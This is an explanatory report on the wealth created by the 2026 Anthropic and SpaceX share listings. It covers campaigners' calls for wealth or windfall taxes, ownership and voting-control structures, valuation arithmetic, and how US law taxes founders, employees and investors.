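# The warning that untaxed wealth from AI share listings will entrench billionaire insiders

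## The warning and the argument behind it

On November 19, 2026, shares in Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange after the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. An IPO, or listing, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. That afternoon Common Dreams, a progressive news site, warned in the headline of *Public Warning* (2026) that without a tax, the extreme wealth from AI listings would "enshrine billionaire insiders." One campaigner argued that AI money already "distorts the balance of power in our democracy" and would now have "billions more to shape the rules meant to hold it accountable."

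"Insiders" here means the founders, executives, employees and early investors who held shares before the IPO. The term does not refer to illegal trading. The warning covered AI listings in general, and Anthropic's was the second of an expected three. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, went public in June. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has sent a confidential draft filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, but its chief executive Sam Altman said in September that it would not list in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Klein and Glazer Urge Wealth Taxes and a Block on AI IPOs* (2026).

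While Anthropic's executives were at the Nasdaq building in Times Square for the opening bell, several dozen people rallied outside against the listing. Pak (2026), in *Protestors against Anthropic IPO arrested after rally in Times Square*, photographed the rally and the sit-in that followed, at which police arrested four people. Some signs read "Stop Tech Oligarchs" and others "Freeze AI." Hendrix (2026), in *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say*, heard speeches about pensions, hospitals, surveillance and the climate. A San Francisco protest over AI risk ended in four more arrests outside Anthropic's headquarters, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). The tax warning was one of many complaints that day, and most of the others would remain even if every insider paid all the tax due.

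### What a listing does for people who already own shares

A share in a private company has no public price. Its owner can point to what the last private investor paid, and can sometimes find a buyer, but often needs the company's consent to sell. After an IPO, the share has a public price that changes throughout the trading day, and the owner can sell it on the stock market, usually after a waiting period of some months.

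SpaceX shows how large the effect can be. Before its June listing, Asia Times reported that the company expected to raise $75 billion by selling about 4% of its shares, and that Musk owned around 42%. The offering price of $135 a share, set by the sale of that 4%, valued the whole company at $1.77 trillion. This made Musk's stake worth more than $700 billion on paper without him having to sell any shares.

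US income tax generally applies to a gain only when it is realized, usually through a sale. Until then, the rise in value is an unrealized gain, or a gain "on paper". A founder who paid one cent each for a million shares would hold $83 million of stock at Anthropic's offering price of $83. Nearly all of that would be unrealized gain, and the founder would owe no income tax on it. If the founder sold a tenth of the shares, tax would be due on the gain in that tenth.

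A wealth tax, by contrast, falls on the value of what a person owns, even if they don't sell it. At an illustrative rate of 2% a year, the same founder would owe $1.66 million in the first year. If the share price then halved, the next bill on the same million shares would be $830,000, and the founder would not automatically get back any of the first payment. Critics of wealth taxes have long objected to this, while critics of income tax object that the founder could become very rich, stay rich for decades and owe little.

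### The argument in four claims

The warning packs a good deal into one sentence. Spelled out, it needs all of the following:

1. AI listings create very large fortunes for insiders.
2. Present law leaves those fortunes largely untaxed.
3. Money on that scale buys influence over the rules for AI.
4. A tax would reduce that influence.

Each can fail without the others, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

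The claim that the fortunes exist is the easiest to check, because a company that lists must name its largest shareholders. Large personal stakes at a high and lasting share price would support the claim. It would look weaker if other companies and pension funds held most of the stock, or if the price collapsed before insiders could sell. "Create" is also a loose word, since most insiders were already rich on paper at the last private valuation, and the listing gave them a public price and a way to sell their shares.

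Some of the evidence offered at the time was more vivid than informative. The title of Common Dreams' *Anthropic Team Now Worth More Than Bottom Third of All US Households* (2026) uses a comparison made by an investment firm's chief executive. But poor households own very little, and many owe more than they own, so a fortune can exceed their combined wealth well before it is large relative to the economy. The comparison reflects how little the bottom third owns at least as much as how much the Anthropic team owns.

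"Untaxed" can mean *not yet* taxed, which is true of any unrealized gain, or *never* taxed, which is a much stronger claim. Legal ways for a gain to escape income tax for good would support the stronger claim, if there were also signs that AI insiders use them. One way is to give shares to charity, and the founders of both Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to give away large portions of their stock after listing. In UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire*, the legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains that such a donor can deduct the gift's full market value from other income and also avoids the tax that a sale would have brought. This evidence is awkward for the campaigners because the donor no longer owns the fortune, though they may keep some say over how a charity spends it. A large tax bill would count against the claim altogether, for instance if employees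 owe tax on shares as wages or if founders sell.

The claim about influence makes this a warning about democracy. AI interests spent heavily on the 2026 elections, which is fairly easy to document, but the claim requires that such spending affect what legislators do, which is much harder to show. Renta (2025), in *Who Will Control AI?*, describes how venture capitalists, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg set off a race among states to rewrite corporate law and won changes that strengthen insiders. Rich people changing the rules they live under is close to what the campaigner feared, but these rules governed companies and their shareholders and were not specific to AI.

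Others argue from wealth in general. The Berkeley economist Gabriel Zucman, in the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm*, sees "a tension between extreme wealth" and a well-functioning democracy. If Zucman is right, the same tension exists with an oil or retail fortune, and AI listings matter because of their size. Evidence against his view would include well-funded candidates who lose, or AI donors who cancel each other out. Insiders also do not all want the same rules. A founder who spends money to tighten AI regulation weakens the simple version of the warning, though perhaps not for someone who objects to any billionaire having that much influence.

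The phrase "AI money" is also ambiguous. It can mean the proceeds from selling new shares, which go to the company, or the value of the shares that insiders keep. Either can pay for politics, since the company can hire lobbyists and fund political committees, and the founder can write a personal check. But a tax on the founder's wealth doesn't take money from the company. If most of the political spending turns out to be corporate, the campaigner could be right about AI money and still have proposed the wrong remedy.

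The remaining claim is that a tax would help. In *The Billionaire Problem Has Only One Solution* (The Walrus, 2026), Linda McQuaig and Neil Brooks argue that the progressive taxes leading nations adopted in the early 1900s greatly weakened the hold of the ultra-wealthy. But two world wars and the Depression also destroyed fortunes in those decades, so taxation was not the only cause. Marquis (2026), in *Billionaires Are the Symptom, Not the Disease*, calls wealth taxes justified and overdue, but expects wealth to keep concentrating in the same few hands until governments confront corporate power directly.

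Simple arithmetic supports Marquis's view. Someone with $10 billion who pays 2% has $9.8 billion left, and even a lavish political campaign costs a small fraction of that. High rates kept up over decades could shrink such a fortune, or at least stop it from growing, but they would have little effect on the next election. A finding that political giving falls when large fortunes shrink would therefore be good evidence for the claim, while a finding that donors pay the tax and give just as much would count against it.

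### What the campaigners wanted

People who opposed the AI listings that autumn agreed on rather little beyond the opposition. Only some of them asked for a tax.

The plainest tax demand came from Action Collective's petition *Tell Congress*, which asks for "a federal tax on IPO windfalls or a wealth tax." A windfall tax would presumably be charged once, on the gain revealed by a listing, while a wealth tax is usually charged every year and would also apply to fortunes unrelated to AI. The petition gives no rate or threshold and does not define a windfall, so nobody could estimate how much it would raise. The revenue would go to infrastructure, job training and protecting communities from market crashes.

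Action Collective bases its case on fairness. It says insiders got rich from Anthropic's offering, which it puts at $81 billion, while the public gives data centers tax breaks and pays higher electricity prices. The case never mentions political influence, so someone who rejects the argument about influence could still sign.

Naomi Klein, the author, and Ilana Glazer, the comedian, went further in a November 2 column in *The Guardian*. They called for billionaire wealth taxes, starting in California and New York, and legal measures to block further technology IPOs, EconoTimes reported. California voters rejected a billionaire tax that same month. Blocking IPOs would make a wealth tax somewhat harder to administer, because tax officials can value listed shares at the price the exchange publishes but have difficulty valuing private ones. Insiders would still own their companies and the tax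 would still apply to them, but every assessment would invite a dispute over what the shares were worth.

A third proposal, on safety, came about five weeks before Anthropic's debut. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (2026) objects to a company disclosing a risk of catastrophe to humanity and then selling shares before any public authority can evaluate the risk or stop deployment. A tax would not meet this objection, nor would it settle the concerns about corporate oversight in Oxfam America's analysis *Anthropic IPO Raises Concerns Around Extreme AI Risks*, which lists six major risks. One of the arrested Times Square protesters described their demand as a freeze on reckless AI development and no bailout for Big Tech when the bubble bursts.

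### Who bears the risk

Klein and Glazer's main worry, shared by many of the protesters, was retirement savings, which is a separate argument from the four claims. Many American workers save through a 401(k), an employer's retirement account, and much of that money is in index funds. An index fund buys the companies on a published list, broadly in proportion to their size, without judging whether their prices are sensible. When a very large company joins the list, the fund buys its shares, and savers become part-owners without having chosen to.

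This can happen soon after a listing. For SpaceX it could take as few as five trading days, according to *A New Way to Transfer Wealth from Working People to Billionaires Hits the Market* (2026), a statement from Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation. The group pointed out that SpaceX was valued at almost 100 times its sales when it listed. It argued that early investors could sell at that price and leave savers with the loss if the price fell. It also cited a preliminary analysis by the law firm Gupta Wessler, which concluded that index-fund managers who buy SpaceX shares without examining the company themselves may face claims for breach of duty.

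Campaigners applied the argument to Anthropic. Wilkins (2026), in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*, quotes a press release from the group Stop Funding Billionaires that contrasted insiders who can sell with retirement money in "slower moving index funds." Jose Gonzalez, an activist with the group, named teachers, firefighters and civil servants as the people who would bear the losses. Action Collective cites a JP Morgan figure that AI-linked companies make up 49% of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. That figure supports the worry about a crash better than the worry about listings, because most of those companies went public long before Anthropic did. *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy's Financing Web* (Roosevelt Institute, 2026) stresses that people who own no AI stock would also bear the risks of a downturn.

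The retirement argument fits poorly with the claim that the fortunes go untaxed. An insider who sells shares to an index fund has realized the gain and ordinarily owes tax on it. An insider who keeps the shares to defer the tax bears any fall in price along with the savers. Different insiders may choose differently, and one person can sell some shares and keep the rest. But no one can both sell and keep the same share, so a campaigner who presses both complaints at full strength is counting some of the money twice.

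Defenders of listings reply that going public broadens ownership and requires more disclosure. While a company is private, its gains go to insiders and the investors it lets in. After the IPO, anyone can buy a share, and the index funds that expose savers to a fall also give them part of any rise. A listed company must also publish accounts and describe its risks, and its executives answer to many more shareholders. The objection about catastrophic risk draws on these disclosures. Klein and Glazer cite Theranos, the failed blood-testing company, as a cautionary example, but Theranos never listed, and its secrecy helped the fraud run so long.

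Americans for Financial Reform grants much of this. The group holds that large companies benefit the economy more when they go public than when they operate in the secrecy of private markets. But it complains that policymakers have since weakened what the public gets in return. Texas now lets companies incorporated there set a minimum shareholding for anyone who wants to sue insiders or put a proposal to a vote, and the SEC allows companies to list with clauses that force shareholders into arbitration. Further SEC proposals would let newly listed companies withhold information about risks, executive pay and deals with related parties. SpaceX used both the Texas law and the arbitration policy. It put about 4% of the company on sale, and its new shareholders got a claim on future profits but almost no say in how Musk runs it.

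## Who holds the new wealth: company filings and share prices

Before a US company can sell shares to the public, it must file a prospectus with the SEC that describes its business and finances and names its largest owners. The prospectuses of SpaceX and Anthropic are the best evidence on the warning's first claim, that AI listings create great fortunes for insiders. OpenAI's draft filing is confidential, and the company has published nothing comparable. It was still private in early December, so figures for its insiders' wealth are based on private share sales.

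### SpaceX: one very large fortune

SpaceX counts as an AI listing because in February 2026 it took over xAI, Musk's AI company, which developed the chatbot Grok. *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gives the final terms of the IPO as 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, or $75 billion. SpaceX also gave its underwriters, the banks that ran the sale, a 30-day option to buy 83 million more shares at the same price, which would bring the total to about $86 billion.

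SpaceX would have 13.08 billion shares after its offering, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of its prospectus from nine days before trading began. Musk holds 6.07 billion of them, or 46%. But 1.3 billion of his shares are restricted, so he keeps them only if certain conditions are met. For a billion of these, SpaceX must reach a series of market-value targets and establish a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. The rest depend on similar targets and on very large data centers in space.

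At $135 a share, Musk's stake was worth $819 billion with his restricted shares and $643 billion without them. He also has options on another 350 million shares. The 42% that Asia Times reported fits a count that includes the options but not the restricted shares. Counted that way, his stake is worth $691 billion, before subtracting the cost of exercising the options. This is less than 42% of $1.77 trillion because the $1.77 trillion includes the restricted shares.

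Everyone else in the ownership table holds far less. Antonio Gracias, a director, runs Valor Equity Partners, whose funds hold 503 million shares worth $68 billion. He disclaims ownership of them beyond his own financial interest, since most of the money in such funds belongs to outside investors. Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, has about $1.7 billion in shares, and Bret Johnsen, the finance chief, about $1.2 billion, including some options.

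Employees hold stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a price fixed in advance, and restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises of shares. At the end of March, SpaceX had 134 million options on ordinary Class A shares, with an average purchase price of $27.65 per share, and 129 million RSUs. At the offering price, the options and RSUs together were worth roughly $32 billion, about a twentieth of the value of Musk's unrestricted shares. Employees also own shares outright, which the ownership table does not cover.

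### What Anthropic raised, and from whom

Anthropic's IPO began with 980 million shares at $83 each, worth $81.3 billion. The underwriters then bought 147 million more, and Anthropic (2026) put the final total at $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion. Seven companies bought another $26 billion of stock at the same price in a private sale: Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC.

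Existing shareholders sold 23.6 million shares in the IPO, for about $2 billion. David Trainer, who heads the research firm New Constructs, had called the offering a "cashout for Wall Street" in the title of a report quoted in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). If he meant the early investors, the figures don't support his claim so far, because only 2% of the shares sold in the IPO came from existing owners. The October filing listed all seven of Anthropic's founders as possible sellers. Even if they sold all 23.6 million shares, they gave up only 1.4% of what they owned.

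Anthropic has already committed most of the money it raised. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company keeps about $117 billion from the two sales after costs and owes $70.7 billion under contracts in the twelve months from the end of September. Nearly all of its roughly $900 billion in longer-term commitments is for computing, including the $1.25 billion a month it agreed in May to pay SpaceX until May 2029 to use its data centers. Anthropic could still find money for lobbying, but the $117 billion is a poor measure of how much it could spend.

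### Why one closing price gave two valuations

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day. Cameron reported that this made the company worth $1.27 trillion, while ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) had roughly $1.75 trillion. A company's market value is its share price times its number of shares, so each report implies a share count:

- $1.27 trillion ÷ $97.17 = 13.1 billion shares
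- $1.75 trillion ÷ $97.17 = 18.0 billion shares

Anthropic's filings support two counts of its shares. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the final prospectus, found 13.22 billion shares outstanding after the two sales, and 18.14 billion when it included every further share that Anthropic may have to issue. Analysts call the larger figure the fully diluted count. Of the 4.9 billion additional shares, Amazon can get 1.55 billion by converting loans it made to Anthropic. Most of the rest are employees' options and awards.

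The $1.27 trillion figure is consistent with an earlier count of 13.09 billion shares, from before Anthropic enlarged the offering. The final count, including the underwriters' extra shares, is 13.37 billion, which gives $1.30 trillion. Bhuiyan (2026) reports that figure in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, and it is correct for the shares that existed that evening. The $1.75 trillion figure is a fair estimate of what the company's stock would have been worth if every potential share had already been issued.

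Mixing the two share counts can mislead readers. Cameron wrote that the valuation briefly passed $2 trillion and "cooled to $1.27 trillion by the close", which looks like a fall of more than a third. But the $2 trillion figure used the larger count and the opening price of $111.50, and the share price fell 13% from there to the close. Nine days before the listing, Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, had collected valuations from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion, all based on the same proposed price range.

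This changes insiders' percentage stakes but not the value of their shares, which depends only on the price and the number they hold. The founders own 12.6% of the shares outstanding but only about 9% on the fully diluted count.

### Who owns Anthropic

The table uses the 13.22 billion shares outstanding before the underwriters' extra purchase. The figures come from Cape Fear Advisors and, for the founders, from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The last row is what remains after subtracting the others.

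| Holder | Shares | Share of company | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.94 billion | 14.6% | $161 billion |
| Google | 1.77 billion | 13.4% | $147 billion |
| Seven founders together | 1.67 billion | 12.6% | $139 billion |
| Buyers in the IPO | 0.98 billion | 7.4% | $81 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 0.85 billion | 6.4% | $70 billion |
| Private sale, other than to Google | 0.19 billion | 1.5% | $16 billion |
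| Everyone else | 5.82 billion | 44.0% | $483 billion |

The two largest named owners of Anthropic are companies, Amazon and Google. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, calculated that they had invested about $51 billion and had a paper gain of roughly $260 billion. If Amazon converted all its loans, it would own 23.6% of Anthropic. These gains belong to the shareholders of Amazon and of Google's parent Alphabet, who include both index-fund savers and the billionaires who founded those companies. The gains are therefore not, at least directly, the personal fortunes the campaigners had in mind.

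"Everyone else" is the largest row and the least transparent. It covers venture capital funds, other private backers, and current and former employees who already own shares. A prospectus must name directors, top executives and anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting stock, so a fund with 2% of Anthropic, worth $22 billion, may go unnamed. A few stakes are known from other sources. Sound Ventures, the firm of the actor Ashton Kutcher, invested $435 million, and Cameron puts its holding at around $7 billion. Kutcher's personal share is not public, and much of the gain may again belong to the fund's investors.

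The new public shareholders got 7.4% of the company, or 8.4% including the underwriters' extra shares. By the end of the first day, those who bought at $83 had gained 17%, while those who bought at the opening price of $111.50 had lost 13%.

### The employees' quarter of a trillion dollars

Cameron also used Anthropic's filings to count the shares promised to employees: about 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other awards. Each option counts at the share price minus the price the employee must pay. The other awards count at the full share price, on the assumption that employees pay nothing for them.

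At the $83 offering price:

- Options: 1.8 billion × ($83 − $2.91) = $144 billion
- Other awards: 1.1 billion × $83 = $91 billion
- Total: about $235 billion

At the first-day close of $97.17:

- Options: 1.8 billion × ($97.17 − $2.91) = $170 billion
- Other awards: 1.1 billion × $97.17 = $107 billion
- Total: about $277 billion

This agrees with Cameron's "close to a quarter of a trillion dollars" and "over $270 billion." Subtracting the average exercise price of $2.91 from $83 makes little difference. It would make a large difference for someone hired last year whose options have a much higher exercise price, but an average doesn't show such cases.

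The total is too high in that it includes some awards that have not vested, which employees usually lose if they leave early. It is also before tax. On the other hand, it leaves out shares that employees already own, which are in the last row of the ownership table.

Anthropic had around 5,300 employees at the end of September. Dividing $235 billion among them gives $44 million each, but that average is of little use because former employees hold some of the options and early hires have far more than recent ones. Cameron cites estimates from Hill.com that nearly every worker became a millionaire on paper, that up to 2,800 had more than $10 million and that 600 early employees had more than $100 million. These estimates come from a model of typical pay packages, so their accuracy depends on the model's assumptions about when employees joined.

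The campaigners' phrase "billionaire insiders" describes SpaceX much better than it describes Anthropic. Anthropic's founders and employees together have claims worth roughly $375 billion, and well over half of that belongs to people who are mostly very rich but not billionaires.

### How outsiders estimate a founder's fortune

In *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, Lichtenberg (2026) multiplied each founder's holding in the October filing's ownership table by $58.90, the share price private investors paid in the spring. The seven have almost equal stakes, from 232 million shares for Sam McCandlish to 244 million for Tom Brown. At that price, each stake was worth between $13.7 billion and $14.4 billion.

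At the IPO price, the same shares are worth between $19.2 billion and $20.3 billion. The listing raised the founders' paper fortunes by about 41% in half a year, but all seven already had many billions of dollars each.

The $58.90 share price used in these estimates may be too high for the founders' shares, because investors in the spring got preferred stock, which carries rights that ordinary shares lack. The share counts include some options, but the table does not list their exercise prices. The estimates also leave out debts, other assets and the founders' pledge to give most of the money away.

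Small choices about what to count can also change the ranking. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, still votes 4.6 million shares that he has given to charitable accounts. Counting them moves him from sixth to first of the seven. Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic from the start and is often called a co-founder, but he is not part of the group that controls the founders' special share, and the filing does not disclose his stake.

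Musk's SpaceX fortune is harder to value because of his restricted shares. Someone who thinks the Mars condition will never be met should value a billion of them at zero, while counting them like ordinary shares would add $135 billion to the total.

### Control at SpaceX

Voting control at SpaceX differs widely from share ownership because the company has two classes of stock. Class A shares, the kind it sold to the public, carry one vote each, while Class B shares, known as supervoting shares, carry ten. Musk owns nearly 92% of Class B and has 82.4% of all votes. That total includes the restricted shares, so about a fifth of the votes at SpaceX come from shares that Musk has not yet earned.

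Class B holders elect just over half of the board by themselves. Removing Musk as chief executive, chairman or director takes a majority of the Class B votes, so in practice nobody can remove him without his consent.

Texas law also limits what other shareholders can do. To sue directors on the company's behalf, a shareholder or group needs 3% of the stock, which was worth $53 billion at the offering price. Among the holders in the ownership table, only Musk and the Valor funds have that much, and Gracias of Valor sits on the board. To put a proposal to a vote, a shareholder needs $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares, must have held it for six months, and must solicit holders of at least 67% of the votes. Since all the other shareholders together have less than 18% of the votes, no one can reach 67% without soliciting Musk.

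SpaceX tells investors that its takeover defenses discourage inadequate bids and give the board time to negotiate a better one. Supporters of founder control often add that it lets a company pursue projects that take decades. These are real arguments for entrenching Musk, but they are not evidence against the claim that the arrangement entrenches him.

Selling shares would reduce Musk's control only slowly. A Class B share turns into Class A when its owner sells it to an outsider. Based on the prospectus figures, Musk could sell all his Class A stock and most of his Class B, keep about 12% of the company, and still have a majority of the votes. He could keep choosing most of the board with only around 4%, provided the other Class B holders kept their shares. A tax that forced him to sell a few percent of his stock each year would leave him in control for decades.

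### Control at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders also have a special share, but they split power with a trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share that belongs to a company the seven founders set up. The share pays nothing and always carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Ordinary Class A shares, including those the public bought, carry the other 49.9%. Amazon, Google and the buyers in the private sale own Class N stock, which has no vote except where the law requires one.

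Class A shares carry votes, but the founders can outvote all the other holders together, so for most decisions those votes make little difference. 24/7 Wall St. was close but not quite right when it concluded that public buyers get "economics without a vote", on the same terms as Amazon and Google.

The general vote elects only three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects the other four. As Zinner explains, the trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus. The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of the company's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit.

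Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must weigh shareholders' returns against the interests of people the company's conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This status lets directors turn down profit but does not give the public any votes.

Whether all this entrenches insiders depends on which insiders one means. The Class F share protects the founders from outside shareholders. Its 50.1% vote doesn't depend on how much ordinary stock they own, so they could sell or give away most of their wealth without losing that vote. The trust, however, can appoint a majority of the board against the founders' wishes, which nobody at SpaceX can do to Musk. That is a real restraint on paper, but the trustees pick their own successors and answer to no one outside, and a filing can't show whether they would ever overrule a founder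 on an important matter.

### What the shares would fetch

Many insiders have agreed to a lock-up, a period after an IPO when they can't sell, which keeps heavy selling from pushing the price down. The terms can vary within one listing. SpaceX set aside 5% of its offering, worth $3.75 billion, for employees and others its executives chose, and the lock-up did not apply to anyone who bought those shares. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the seven companies in Anthropic's private sale have no lock-up either, though the law restricts how soon they can resell unregistered stock.

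A prospectus can give the date on which a lock-up ends, but the share price on that date can't be known in advance. On November 20, its second day of trading, Anthropic's stock fell back almost to $83 before closing at $88.91, Zinner reports. A founder's 240 million shares were worth $26.8 billion at the first day's opening price and $21.3 billion at that close. The employees' options and awards lost about $24 billion in value between the first day's close and the second's. SpaceX was worth $2.1 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in June and about $1.95 trillion on November 19, according to ABC News. That was still above its value at the offering.

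Even a steady price would overstate what insiders could collect, because it reflects only the shares that change hands. Anthropic's founders own about one and a half times as many shares as the company sold in its IPO, the largest on record. If they all tried to sell at once, they would need buyers for $139 billion of stock and would probably drive the price down long before they finished.

Existing owners are known to have taken only $2 billion in cash out of Anthropic's IPO, all from selling their own shares. They can also raise money without selling, by borrowing against their shares. Luke Nosek, a SpaceX director, had pledged 2.4 million of his SpaceX shares, worth about $320 million at the offering price, as security for personal debt. Musk had pledged only 237,530, worth $32 million. Someone with his holdings could borrow far more, though a lender would normally offer less than the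 shares' full price and could demand repayment if the price fell.

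## How US law taxes gains from a listing

The US taxes gains when they are realized, usually through a sale, so a listing does not by itself create a tax bill for someone who already owns shares. The owners who sold $2 billion of stock in Anthropic's IPO owe tax on their gain, while those who kept their shares owe nothing yet. Anthropic owes no income tax on the $91.6 billion it received, because money a company raises by issuing its own shares doesn't count as income.

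Employees are taxed differently because the law counts much of their stock as wages, which affects both the timing and the rate. The top federal rates on wages are 37% for income tax and 2.35% for Medicare, the health program for older Americans. Long-term capital gains, on assets held for more than a year, are taxed at up to 20%, plus a 3.8% tax on investment income. California taxes both wages and gains at up to 13.3%, and people with very high incomes can deduct almost none of that tax from their federal income. A Californian at the top rates therefore pays about 52.7% of any extra wages and 37.1% of any extra long-term gain.

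Stock options come in two main kinds. US law taxes the gain on a nonqualified option as wages when the employee exercises the option by buying the shares at its fixed price. The gain on an incentive option can count as a capital gain instead if the employee meets certain conditions.

| Holder | When tax falls due | Top federal rate | Top California rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee with RSUs | Delivery of the shares | 39.35% | 13.3% |
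| Employee with nonqualified options | Exercise | 39.35% | 13.3% |
| Employee with incentive options | Sale, though a minimum tax may apply at exercise | 23.8% | 13.3% |
| Founder | Sale | 23.8% | 13.3% |
| Individual partner in a venture fund | Sale by the fund, or by the partner after receiving shares | 23.8% | 13.3% |
| Corporate investor such as Amazon | Sale | 21% | 8.84%, on California's share of the gain |
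| Pension fund | Never | None | None |
| Foreign investor | Usually never | None | None |

### Ten million dollars of RSUs and a $20 billion stake

An RSU holder owes no tax on the shares until they arrive. Their full market value then counts as wages, much as if the employee had received a cash bonus and spent it on stock. At most private companies, according to CNBC's *California IPO tax windfall*, employees get the shares only after they have worked for a set period and the company has gone public or been bought. Several years of awards can then become taxable at once. SpaceX required only continued employment, so many of its staff had been paying tax on their RSUs for years before the June listing.

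Suppose an Anthropic employee in California, already in the top brackets, receives RSU shares worth $10 million at the $83 offering price:

- Federal income tax: 37% × $10 million = $3.70 million
- Medicare tax: 2.35% × $10 million = $0.24 million
- California income tax: 13.3% × $10 million = $1.33 million
- Total: $5.27 million

A founder who bought 240 million shares for almost nothing has a stake worth about $20 billion and is 2,000 times richer than the employee. If the founder sells none of the shares, there is no realized gain and so no tax, while the employee owes $5.27 million.

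Founders usually get their shares when the company is new. If the shares come with conditions, such as staying for four years, the founder can choose within 30 days to pay wage tax on their value at that point, which is almost nothing. All later growth is then taxed as capital gain. A founder who sells $10 million of stock owes $3.71 million, about $1.6 million less than the employee owes on the same amount.

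There are reasons to tax the employee earlier than the founder. The employee has received pay, and exempting pay in shares would give companies a strong reason to stop paying cash. The founder has received nothing new, and the stake may lose its value before it produces any money. These reasons do less to justify the founder's lower rate after a sale.

Unlike the founder, the employee also risks being taxed on value that the shares lose before they can be sold. The employer normally holds back enough shares to cover most of the tax, which would leave this employee with about 57,000 shares worth $4.7 million. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their stock until next spring. If the price halved by then, the remaining shares would be worth $2.4 million, but the tax would still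 be $5.27 million. The employee could deduct the loss from other capital gains, but from only $3,000 a year of other income.

If the price instead doubled, the employee would owe no tax on the increase until they sold the shares. From delivery onward, the employee is taxed like any other shareholder, including the founder.

### Options

Options leave more room for planning, because the employee chooses when to exercise them. If shares are worth $83 each, an employee who exercises 10,000 Anthropic options at the average exercise price of $2.91 pays $29,100 for stock worth $830,000. With nonqualified options, the $800,900 difference counts as wages immediately, and the tax is about $422,000.

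With incentive options, the employee owes no ordinary income tax at exercise. But the same $800,900 counts as income under the alternative minimum tax, a parallel federal calculation with fewer deductions and a top rate of 28%. The employee could owe up to $224,000 before selling any shares, though they can recover some or all of it later as a credit. If the employee then sells at least a year after exercising and two years after the company granted the options, the whole profit is long-term gain. If the share price hasn't changed, the combined federal and California tax would be about $297,000.

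The law limits this treatment to options on $100,000 of stock that become exercisable in each calendar year, measured by the share price on the grant date. This favors people who joined early. At a grant price of $2.91, the limit covers about 34,000 shares, which were worth $2.9 million at the IPO. At $58.90, the price investors paid last spring, it covers fewer than 1,700 shares. Later employees with large grants must therefore hold mostly nonqualified options or RSUs.

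Secfi, a company that finances option purchases, gives the example of an employee with a $20 million gain. She keeps about $12.4 million after tax if she exercises early, compared with $9.3 million if the whole gain is taxed as ordinary income. Secfi has a commercial interest in early exercise, and its example assumes that her employer succeeds. If the employer fails after she exercises, she can lose both the purchase price and much of the tax she paid.

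### Funds and other investors

A venture fund is normally a partnership and pays no income tax itself. When it sells shares, each partner reports part of the gain. The fund can also give the shares to its partners, who then generally owe tax only when they sell. Fund managers often take about a fifth of the profits, and that portion counts as long-term gain if the fund held the shares for more than three years.

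Much of this tax will arrive slowly. In *Do Mega-IPOs ... Mark a Changing Relationship Between Public and Private Markets?*, the investment adviser Cambridge Associates expected funds to pay out their gains gradually, because the companies would sell only small parts of their stock at first and SpaceX would end its lock-ups in stages. It also suggested ways for taxable investors to offset or defer the tax. One is direct indexing, in which an investor owns many individual stocks instead of an index fund, sells those that have fallen, and uses the losses to offset gains elsewhere.

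Some of the funds' partners are pension funds, charities and university endowments. Pension funds pay no tax on such gains, although retirees usually owe income tax on their pensions. Private foundations pay 1.39% on investment income, and since 2026 the richest private university endowments pay up to 8%. Foreign investors generally owe no US tax when they sell shares in an American company, but may owe tax at home. The filings don't name most of the partners, so we can't tell from them how much of the early investors' gain belongs to people or institutions not subject to US income tax.

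If Amazon and Google, the largest investors in Anthropic, sold all their Anthropic stock, they would owe about $55 billion in federal corporate tax on a combined paper gain of roughly $260 billion. That tax is deferred until they sell, just as a founder's is.

### Borrowing, and what happens at death

A founder who borrows against shares owes no income tax on the loan, because money the founder has to repay is not income.

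To have $100 million left after tax, a California founder whose shares originally cost almost nothing must sell $159 million of stock and pay $59 million in tax. If the founder instead borrows the $100 million at an illustrative 5%, the interest is $5 million a year. The total interest would take nearly twelve years to equal the tax, and the founder would meanwhile keep the shares and any growth in their price. The finance professor Will Gornall told CNBC that employees who borrowed rather than sold were more likely to reduce California's revenue than those who sold early. But employees can't avoid the wage tax on RSUs by borrowing, since it is due whether or not they sell.

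It is hard to tell how much AI insiders borrow. CNBC reports that Musk has borrowed against billions of dollars' worth of Tesla shares, but SpaceX's prospectus showed that he had pledged only $32 million of his SpaceX stock for loans.

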